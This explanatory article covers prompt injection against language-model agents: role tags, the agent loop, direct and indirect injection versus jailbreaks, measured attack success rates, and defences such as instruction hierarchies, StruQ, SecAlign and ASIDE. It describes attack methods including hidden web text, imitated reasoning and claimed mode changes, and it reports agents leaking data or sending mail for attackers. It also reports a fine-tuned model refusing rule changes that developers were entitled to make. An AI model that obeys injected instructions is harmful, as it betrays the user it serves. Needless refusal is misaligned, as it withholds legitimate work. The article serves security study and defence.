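# How language models handle manipulated and chained inputs

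## How a language model takes in a chain of inputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Developers first put these models into chatbots, and now also build them into assistants that read email, search the web, edit files and send messages. Such an assistant processes a long series of inputs, and the user may have typed only one line of it. The rest comes from web pages, documents, other people's messages, the output of other software and the assistant's own earlier notes. Anyone who controls one of these inputs can try to steer what the model does with the others. Security researchers have studied this problem since 2022, mostly under the name prompt injection, and it starts with the form in which the inputs reach the model.

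### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text. The model's context is everything it receives as input at a given step. As Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one call.

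A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the model receives a single string. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares the two views. The string joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. The model has no other information except what it learned in training, so if an exchange is deleted from the string, the model has no record of it.

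Role tags restore some structure by marking the source of each stretch of text in the string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to formatting conversations for open models, describes these tags and notes that the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". The tags differ between models, even between chat models built from the same base model, and a model given the wrong ones performs far worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's reply is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

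Harmony, the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, has five roles. The system role holds settings such as the date, and the developer role holds instructions and the list of available tools. The user, assistant and tool roles hold the user's input, the model's output and the results of tool calls. Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header, which contains the role, from the content, and 200007 closes the message. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. By the time the model can answer, its input contains the settings, the developer's request for a friendly tone, definitions of three functions, the question, the model's note that it needs the weather function, the call to that function and the result, which reports sunshine. These are joined into one continuous string that ends with the opening of a new assistant message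 for the model to complete.

An outsider usually cannot forge these markers by typing them. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises anyone who trains a chat model to register them as special tokens, which the software never splits. Providers also clean up what users type, so that a typed tag reaches the model as several ordinary tokens instead of the real marker. The model is supposed to treat text under the user tag as a request to act on, and text under the tool tag as outside information with no authority to give orders. When instructions conflict, the harmony format ranks system above developer, then user, then assistant, then tool. No program checks this ranking, which the model has learned in training and applies imperfectly.

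That is perhaps less surprising given the origin of roles, which Ye and colleagues describe as a formatting trick. In 2020, a user who sent GPT-3 an arithmetic problem might get another problem back, because the model continued the text. People therefore typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" to make an answer the likely continuation. ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that software inserts and users cannot change. The tool tag was added later for the results of simple function calls, and it now carries everything an agent receives from the outside world.

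### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and read their results. The running example is an assistant that can access a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to summarise the morning's inbox and book a meeting with a colleague who emailed to suggest one. One of the other emails is from a stranger.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a test of how agents cope with hostile inputs, write the loop in a notation that needs only a few symbols. With slightly shorter letters, step *t* goes as follows:

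1. The software assembles the context, Cₜ = (D, U, Aₜ, Eₜ). D is the developer's rules and U the user's request. Aₜ is the record of what the agent has written and proposed so far, and Eₜ is everything that has come back from the environment: tool results, documents, emails, web pages.
2. It turns the context into one sequence of tokens, xₜ = Γ(Cₜ).
3. The model proposes an action, uₜ = Π(xₜ). This is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call.
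4. If it is a tool call, the tool runs and returns a result, oₜ. (A system can put a check before this step that allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.)
5. The software adds uₜ to the agent's record and oₜ to the observations. That gives Cₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again.

In the inbox example, C₀ holds only the developer's rules and the user's request. The model proposes to fetch the unread emails, and the mail tool returns them, including the stranger's. At step 1, the model has read that the colleague suggested Thursday, and it proposes to check Thursday's calendar. At step 2, with the free slots in its context, it proposes to create the event. At step 3, it has the confirmation, so it writes the summary and stops. From step 1 onwards, the stranger's text is part of every input the model receives, including the one it uses to decide what to enter in the calendar.

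Bolin points out that in Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Codex sends the whole conversation again at each call and keeps the beginning unchanged so the server can reuse earlier computation. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and each result stays in the context for later calls until the conversation grows past a set length. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the list of inputs with a shorter one that represents what has happened so far.

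The software separates Cₜ into D, U, Aₜ and Eₜ, so a programmer can easily see which parts deserve trust. The weak point is that the model receives xₜ rather than Cₜ, and in xₜ only role tags mark the division.

### Who can write to each link

An input chain is a sequence of inputs in which earlier items affect how the model handles later ones. The inputs in the inbox chain come from quite different authors.

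| Link in the chain | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company that built the assistant |
| Descriptions of the tools | The same company, and the operator of any outside tool it connects |
| The user's request | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes into it |
| The colleague's email | The colleague, and anyone who has broken into the colleague's account |
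| The stranger's email | Anyone who knows or guesses the address |
| Calendar entries | The user, and anyone who can send an invitation |
| The agent's record of its own steps | The model, under the influence of everything above |
| Notes kept from earlier sessions | The model, under the influence of whatever it read then |

Untrusted input is any input that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. The stranger's email is the obvious example, but the calendar and the colleague's message also count.

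Role tags also don't always match who wrote the text. Codex inserts several items under the user role that the user never typed, including a description of the working directory. It also accepts tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, and such a server can change its list of tools during a conversation. OpenAI's harmony format puts descriptions of function tools in the developer message, so a description written by an outside operator would have a developer's authority. Similarly, in group chats, Zhao and colleagues treat messages from other participants as untrusted even when an agent's software passes them to the model under a role that carries instructions.

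### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it against the wishes of the user or developer. The programmer Simon Willison named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (12 September 2022), a day after Riley Goodside posted examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text included an instruction to ignore that task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. Within days a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten the president.

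Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by inserting a user's entry into a prepared string, so an attacker can enter text that closes the quotation and adds another command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped language models could do the same, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that the comparison can undermine a defence because current models do not enforce a security boundary inside a prompt.

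In these early cases, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks by someone else. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for prompt injection that arrives through data the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and stored notes, and fed them prepared content. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put their instructions in a part of the page that the browser does not display.

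In one session, a tester playing the user asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. It answered, then began asking about the tester's plans and job and whether they had a pen name, and eventually offered a link personalized with the name it had obtained. The hidden text had given the model its goal and told it not to raise suspicion, but hadn't suggested what to say. Greshake and colleagues had less success with GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. Comments planted in a software package could influence its suggestions, but much less so inside larger programs. These demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible in products people were using, but didn't measure how often they would work.

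A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Willison (2024) wrote that they "are not the same thing". The page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test: an attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in a report on attacks against machine learning. Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

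These attacks differ in who is attacking whom. If the user coaxes the inbox assistant into explaining how to make a weapon, that is a jailbreak, aimed at the rules the model's maker trained into it. If the user gets the assistant to ignore the developer's instructions, say to extract their wording, that is direct prompt injection against the developer. If the stranger's email gets the assistant to forward the rest of the inbox, that is indirect prompt injection, and the victim is the user, who only asked for a summary. One attack can combine jailbreaking with indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat blocked jailbreak text when a user typed it but not when it came from a web page.

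### What a chain adds to a single prompt

Unlike a single prompt from one author, a chain of inputs can carry manipulation in from any source the agent reads. Zhao and colleagues could test seven sources on one agent: three group-chat services, an email inbox, a file on disk, public code repositories and a web tutorial. The agent can take in less text from some of these. For example, an agent that needs a colleague's address may fetch the whole contact record. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, propose passing on only the address, in a fixed format that leaves no room for a hidden instruction. They concede that this may not help when the task is to summarise an email, because the model then needs the entire text. The inbox assistant has this problem, and its user has asked for a summary to avoid reading each email.

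In a chain, later steps also build on earlier ones. If an attacker changes one result, oₜ, to o′ₜ, the next input changes too. That may change the next action the model proposes, then the next result, and so on to the final answer. This can happen even when every tool works correctly. If the stranger falsely claims in the email that the colleague can only meet on Friday, the model may look up Friday's calendar, receive an accurate list of free slots and create an event at a time the colleague never offered. Each of those steps is then added to Aₜ, where the model reads it as its own earlier work. For this reason, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* that researchers should analyse a leak of private data as a chain rather than as an isolated injection.

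The remaining difference is that an agent acts. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, observed that a successful trick does little damage when an application shows its output only to the person who typed the input, as when a translation program starts talking like a pirate. An assistant that can search and send email can do more harm. Willison's example was a message asking such an assistant to forward the most interesting emails to an outsider and then delete the evidence. With the tools agents now have, an attack could also transfer money or change security settings. Even fetching a web page can leak data, because the server can record any private detail the model puts in the address, as Yang and colleagues explain. The user of the inbox assistant could receive a faultless summary and a correctly booked meeting, with no sign on the screen that anything else had been sent.

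## Why models follow instructions found in data

The stranger's email in the inbox example can redirect the assistant because a standard language model has no part that separates text it should obey from text it should only read. The model has learned this distinction, as it has learned the ranking of roles, and applies it more strongly in some cases than in others, so it may ignore an instruction in one email and follow a similar instruction, worded differently, in the next.

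### A database query and a prompt

The parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection, enforces a separation between instructions and data. The programmer writes a command with a gap in it, such as a search for the customer whose name is (blank), and the user's entry can only fill that gap. If someone types a command to delete the customer table, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. David C explains that the database engine can never interpret the entry as an instruction, whatever it contains. Some processors enforce a similar division in hardware by tagging each region of memory with its purpose.

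David C gives the contrasting example of a recruitment system that tells a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate hides a request for approval in their CV. The model processes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's request through the same computation, which predicts the next token from everything before it. That computation has no equivalent of the gap in the query.

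Developers can't simply forbid a model to act on anything it finds in data. The user of an inbox assistant, for example, wants it to notice that a colleague has asked for a meeting and to book one. The model therefore has to judge whether acting on a request serves the user, which a database never has to do.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the weakness into a quantity. They treat a model as a function g(s, d) that takes an instruction *s* and some data *d* and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They then add a probe *x*, which is a small extra task, and compare what happens when it sits in the data with what happens when it sits in the instruction:

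sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D is any measure of how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs together would behave the same way in both cases and score 0, while one that never followed instructions in its data would behave very differently and score high.

Nobody can compute this directly, because there are far too many possible outputs and companies often hide their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes with a telltale answer, which they call a witness. In one test item, the instruction asks for the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe, because a sentiment analysis is unlikely to contain that word. To compute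 the practical score, they take the items in which the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction, and measure the share in which it is absent when the probe is in the data.

To build the test, Zverev and colleagues wrote 30 tasks by hand and had GPT-4 expand them into 300 subtasks, each with an instruction and a text. They combined these with 100 handwritten probe-witness pairs, phrased with varying urgency, to make 9,160 items. They placed each probe at random at the beginning or end of the passage. The instruction went in the system message and the data in the user message, or they imitated that division for models without a system role. Their utility score is the share of all items in which the model answers a probe placed in the instruction, which measures whether the model can still do simple tasks on request.

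| Model | Separation, untreated | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, untreated | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested | 79.2% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
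| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |

Before any treatment, the nine models scored from 13.3% to 73.2%. Of every 100 probes, GPT-4 answered about 83 when they were in the instruction, and about 66 of those 83 again when they were in the data. More capable models did not do better, and within a family they often did worse. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, whereas large models do both.

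The untreated scores are probably a little unfair, since companies train chat models to answer users and the test put its data in the user's message. Telling GPT-4 explicitly which block to obey raised its score to 95.3%. It still answered hundreds of probes it had been told to treat as data, even though it had helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The probes are harmless questions, so the score measures how readily a model acts on a stray instruction rather than how well it resists an attacker trying to plant one.

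### What a model uses to tell instructions from data

Role tags are meant to mark which instructions take priority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much authority the tags carry by giving six models conflicting instructions, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict, tested each conflict in both directions, and checked the answers with a program. Given a single constraint, the models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the models satisfied only the system message's constraint in an average of 9.6% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of cases. The models' own habits often determined which constraint they followed. When both constraints were in the user message with no ranking, all six models favoured lowercase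 over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five.

The tags were supposed to settle this kind of conflict, and mostly they didn't. These conflicts were only about formatting, though, and a model that lets a user choose the length of a blog post has not really been hijacked.

Position is another cue. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to treat the system message as the task and the user message as material for it. They left attacks out of the training data so that the model could not pass their test by recognising attacks it had already seen. In the test, the model had to guard a password against hostile users. Training raised the share of attacks it resisted from at most 10% to between 33% and 90%, depending on the attack set.

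The apparent success came from a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the two messages, the outputs barely changed, because the model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checks, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut but exposed another, in which the model gave special authority to whatever was nearest the beginning of the text. When a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the real instruction, performance on one attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens or just changing the position numbers the model receives with each token had a similar effect.

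Style may matter more than either. Ye and colleagues built role probes (unrelated to the probes in Zverev's test), simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in five different role tags, so only the tags could distinguish the examples. Then they applied them to a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags.

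The pattern also held in the case that matters most for agents, where text written in the style of a user carries the tool tag. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, such text still registered as user text with 76% to 88% probability. The probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%, so the tag had some effect, but a weak one.

Ye and colleagues also showed that this affects behaviour. They planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning in user messages containing harmful requests. About 60% of these attacks succeeded across six OpenAI models, which otherwise complied with 0% to 4% of such requests. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the argument. When another model reworded the passages to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

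Simply stating who is speaking can also lead a model to follow a hidden command. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command to leak a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Only 24% of the templates attributed the command to the user, but they filled the entire top 5% when templates were ranked by how strongly the command registered as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. This evidence is weaker than that from the rewording experiment because the surrounding text could have raised success in other ways. The activations also come only from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

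Claims of social standing have a similar effect. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, extended Geng's conflicts to 120,000 prompts and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B. In some prompts, the conflicting instructions came from the system and the user. In others, both were in the user message, and one claimed the backing of most professionals in a survey. Zeng used the model's attention, which draws on earlier tokens, to estimate how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the answer. The system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of the system-user conflicts, while the instruction with majority backing contributed at least as much as the other in 71% of the survey conflicts. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions more often in the system-user conflicts (26% against 16%), so the model did detect the conflict but didn't resolve it in the system's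 favour. This result covers only one small model and the first token of its answers, but it fits the behaviour that Geng and colleagues observed.

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied the wording of an attack on an agent built on GPT-4o mini. In each of 20 scenarios, the first tool result contained the same malicious request in one of four forms: a plain request, an appeal to authority, an appeal to the user's benefit, or a claim that the agent was now in a different mode. The plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 trials (25%), the appeal to authority in 12 (60%), and the claimed change of mode in 15 (75%).

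Rashidi reports no significant pairwise differences, but compared the other wordings only with the appeal to authority. Of these, the plain request came closest to significance (p = 0.054). Rashidi did not test the widest gap, between the plain request and the change of mode, for which the same test gives p of about 0.004. Wording therefore probably did matter here, although 20 scenarios on one older model can't show how much.

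Tags do have some effect, although a tool tag doesn't reliably weaken an attack. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, points out that models learn to respect roles from ordinary training data, because in recorded conversations the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt. If the software mistakenly puts outside text under a genuine privileged tag, that text has more influence on the model, which can strengthen an attack.

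### Training models to rank their inputs

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes the best-known remedy. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, where code may do anything. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and Wallace and colleagues proposed teaching models to rank instructions by source in a similar way. They generated prompts in which instructions from sources of different rank conflict, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers that follow the higher-ranked one. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The method changes only the model's weights, not its architecture or the input format.

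This training had some effect. Geng and colleagues tested six models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best, which they attributed to the training. When either model mentioned the conflict in its answer, it followed the user's constraint alone less than 1% of the time. But GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in only 12% of answers and GPT-4o mini in 2%, and about half of those answers satisfied neither constraint.

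Wang and colleagues found a more basic problem when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace's. They tested it as assistants with rules about what to refuse, such as a financial adviser that must not recommend specific investments, and added a sentence cancelling the rules to either the user's message or the developer's. A model that distinguishes the two roles should refuse in the first case and comply in the second, since developers may cancel their own rules. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the developer's. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so who cancelled the rules made almost no difference. It seems to have learned to recognize overrides and refuse them regardless of their source. The usual tests would count this as a success because they always put the attack in the user's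 message.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends earlier work by defining five levels. It penalizes more serious violations more heavily during training, so letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules brings a larger penalty than a violation between lower levels. Adding levels doesn't by itself address the problem Wang and colleagues found, because the model still has to work out which level each passage belongs to.

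In 2024, Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced structured queries, or StruQ, a method that borrows more directly from databases. The software puts the instruction and the data in separate blocks, marked by reserved tokens that outsiders cannot type. They then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data block sometimes contains an instruction that the correct answer ignores. SecAlign, which Chen and another group of colleagues published in 2025, keeps this kind of format but changes the training. For each input containing an injection, the model gets a good answer, which does the user's task, and a bad one, which does the injected task. Preference training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

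StruQ resembles a parameterised query only in its format. The software guarantees where each block begins and ends, but only training makes the model ignore instructions in the data block. Wang and colleagues' objection also applies to StruQ, because a model can do well on planted instructions by recognising them instead of reading the markers. When Wang and colleagues gave the markers special training, it helped very little.

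This kind of training can also make models less useful. Zverev and colleagues obtained the fine-tuned scores in the table above with preference training on their own data. Across the seven open models, average separation rose from 37.5% to 95.5%, but average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. After training, Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the probes it was supposed to answer. A better training method might reduce utility less, but some of the loss may be harder to avoid. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that learns to distrust suspicious-looking uploads must also distrust the ones its user wants. Such training has also protected models poorly against attackers who can adapt. Ye and colleagues cite work in which people and adaptive programs succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

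### Marking every token

Other remedies change the model's input. A tag at the edge of a passage may be thousands of tokens from the sentence that matters, so researchers have tried to mark each token with its role.

Wang and colleagues used position numbers to put system and user tokens in clearly different ranges. Normally, if the system message ends at position 8, the next token has position 9. They fine-tuned models with a jump of 256 or 512 at that point. With the original training data, Llama's resistance to attempts to extract the password prompt rose from 33% to 62%, and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. Llama's resistance to attempts to gain access rose only from 33% to 37%, and its resistance to another attack set fell from 90% to 85%.

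*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks tokens more thoroughly, by changing their embeddings. An embedding is the list of several thousand numbers that a model first turns each token into. In a standard model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). This preserves the information but changes the embedding's direction. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train. The researchers then fine-tune the model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, texts and answers, with no attacks among them, so that it learns to use the difference.

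The ASIDE paper applied its method, which rotates data embeddings, to six models and compared them with versions that received the same fine-tuning plus special tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. The method raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points and left utility mostly unchanged. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings, produced no consistent gain.

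Its effect on attacks was uneven. On one set of indirect prompt injections in text, the average attack success rate per attempt fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a set built for StruQ, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the results varied by model: the rate dropped from 47% to 8% for Qwen3 8B and barely changed for Llama 2 7B. On RuLES, which tests whether users can persuade a model to break its rules, results did not improve on average.

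Ye and colleagues argue that models follow injected commands because they represent those commands as coming from the user. In an ASIDE model, a simple classifier can perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens from the first layer onward. The model also uses this difference, since it followed almost twice as many injections when Zverev and colleagues gave the injected text the embeddings reserved for instructions. However, it still followed some injections that were correctly marked as data. A reliable signal of where text comes from seems to help a good deal, but the model still learns from examples how much weight to give that signal.

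ASIDE also depends on labels from outside the model. The inbox software could mark every email as data, since it knows where the text came from. It would have more trouble labeling a message the user has pasted into a request, or an email whose instructions the user wants carried out. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges with clear roles and left longer conversations for future work.

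### Whether the problem can be solved

On 8 December 2025, David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, because models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent built into its Atlas browser, letting the model try each attack in a simulator and revise it after reading the agent's reasoning. In one attack the model found, an email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

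OpenAI had just released a new version of the agent's model, trained against the attacks the company had found, and expected such work to materially reduce the real-world risk. David C recommended measures to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

Measured attack success rates have since dropped steeply for some products. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 5 model. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when added protections scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous actions. Without these protections, the success rate was 3.7%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

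Others still call the problem unsolved. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, who works for the security company Pillar and contributes to OWASP, a project that catalogues software vulnerabilities. Fogel said prompt injection remains unsolved because no reliable mechanism enforces boundaries within the model's single sequence of tokens.

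Both sides can be right, because a low success rate does not guarantee that every attack will fail. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, assuming future attacks resemble the tested ones. Even a much lower rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each email independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 emails would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, whereas 1,000 attempts against a correctly parameterised query would all fail.

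Even without a guarantee, a fall from 5.5% to 2.0% would matter a great deal to potential victims, because it would prevent nearly two-thirds of the attacks that used to succeed. Rates may also fall further. The structural argument concerns current models, and a future architecture might enforce more separation between instructions and data than ASIDE does.

The acceptable failure rate depends on what the assistant can do. A rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable if a failure puts a wrong line in an email summary, but probably not if it forwards the user's inbox. David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider may trick it into misusing, and limiting those privileges with ordinary software. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

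## How a manipulated tool result redirects later steps

Suppose the stranger's email in the inbox example claims that every meeting invitation must now include an outside scheduling address. The user has asked only for a summary and a booking. The false claim takes effect over several steps:

1. The agent fetches the unread emails, and the mail tool returns the stranger's along with the rest. The tool has worked correctly, and the claim is now in the context.
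2. The model checks Thursday's calendar, as it would have done anyway. In its notes on what to do next, it adds the outside address to the guest list.
3. It calls the calendar tool to create the event. The call has the right date and the right colleague, plus one extra guest.
4. The calendar service sends the invitation to everyone on the list, with whatever description the model has written. The stranger now has the details of the meeting.

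The manipulated run differs from a normal run in only one argument of one call, so a check on whether the agent is allowed to create events would let that call through.

Models that comply with injected text often seem to act on it in a later step than the one in which they read it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complied with injected text during banking and messaging tasks. The model acted in the same step in which it read the text in 29% of those runs, and later in the rest.

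### Three chances multiplied

For the stranger to do damage, the agent has to read the text, the model has to act on it, and the action has to cause harm. The risk is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(reached) × P(obeyed | reached) × P(harm | obeyed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each chance is calculated only from the runs that got past the previous stage, so the formula doesn't assume that the three are independent. In the inbox example, the first factor is close to 1 because summarising an inbox requires reading it.

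Rashidi, who ran the GPT-4o mini wording test described above, also measured the first two factors by placing the malicious request at different points in the chain. The agent had 20 tasks, each of which used three tools in order, such as finding a file, reading it and saving a note. In each run, one simulated tool result contained the request. The attack counted as a success if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a call that sends, changes or deletes something.

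| Tool result containing the request | Runs that reached it | Obeyed, of those that reached it | Attack success rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Most of the drop from 60% to 20% comes from agents that finished before reaching the attacker's request. In one scenario, the user asked about the week's meetings. The agent emailed the attacker when the calendar result contained the attacker's request. When that request was in the contact list, which came second, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts.

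The four tasks that involved leaking a file support the same point. An agent usually has to search for a file before it can read it, so it seldom stops after one call. In these tasks, the attack worked twice from the first result and three times from the second. Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result as a low-overhead defence, since 12 of the 18 successes came from there, but acknowledges that an attacker who knew about this defence could use the second result instead.

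It is less clear whether models also become harder to persuade as a task goes on. Rashidi suggests that earlier, honest results give the model a firm idea of its task, which makes a late request look irrelevant. The obedience rate falls from 67% (12 of 18 runs) to 29% (2 of 7), but the second sample is small. Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi uses elsewhere, gives p of about 0.18, so chance could easily explain the difference.

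There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. In the three-tool tasks, an agent reached the fourth and fifth positions only if it made unnecessary calls. Rashidi inferred from the number of calls whether an agent had reached the text. A programming error also kept the text out of the tool result in five combinations of task and position.

Rashidi also varied the maximum number of turns but reports the result inconsistently. According to the abstract, attack success stayed stable across limits of three, five and seven turns, and the detailed results for the first position are 60%, 60% and 65%. However, an overview figure shows 10% for a limit of three. The trial counts support 60%, so the 10% is probably a mistake. If so, a shorter limit gave no protection, presumably because the successful attacks needed only a couple of calls.

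Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the injected request at any position. When the request was in the first result, the model made no tool call in 9 of the 20 runs, and in the other 11 it read the request but did not act on it. Rashidi warns that the attack's success rate against Haiku would rise towards the rate for GPT-4o mini if Haiku had to use tools every time. The 11 runs in which it read the request don't support that, although zero out of 11 is still compatible with a true obedience rate of up to about 24%.

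Because the tools were simulated, the experiment provides no evidence about the third factor. If a person reviewed outgoing messages and stopped half of the malicious ones, the risk at the first position would be 0.90 × 0.67 × 0.5, or about 30%. Halving either of the other factors instead would reduce the risk by the same amount.

### Which results a model trusts

In longer tasks, the kind of source seems to matter more than its position. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on 30 tasks that drew on many files, messages and web pages. They placed the same injection in 36 kinds of location and measured its success only in runs where the agent had read it, so differences in how often agents read it don't affect the comparison.

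GPT-5.4 followed inserted instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a code project's README or to-do file as when they were in a code or data file. Success also depended on the requested action. In runs where the model read instructions in a README, they succeeded 79% of the time when the goal involved SQL injection and never when the goal was to delete files.

The risk from manipulated text depends on how often an agent opens the file as well as how often it follows the text inside. Gemini 3.1 Pro also followed text in project documentation at a high rate, but it opened the README and to-do files in under 5% of its runs, so that estimate rests on few cases. It opened code and data files in 77% to 88% of runs. An attacker targeting this agent might therefore succeed more often with text in those files, even if the agent is less likely to follow it there.

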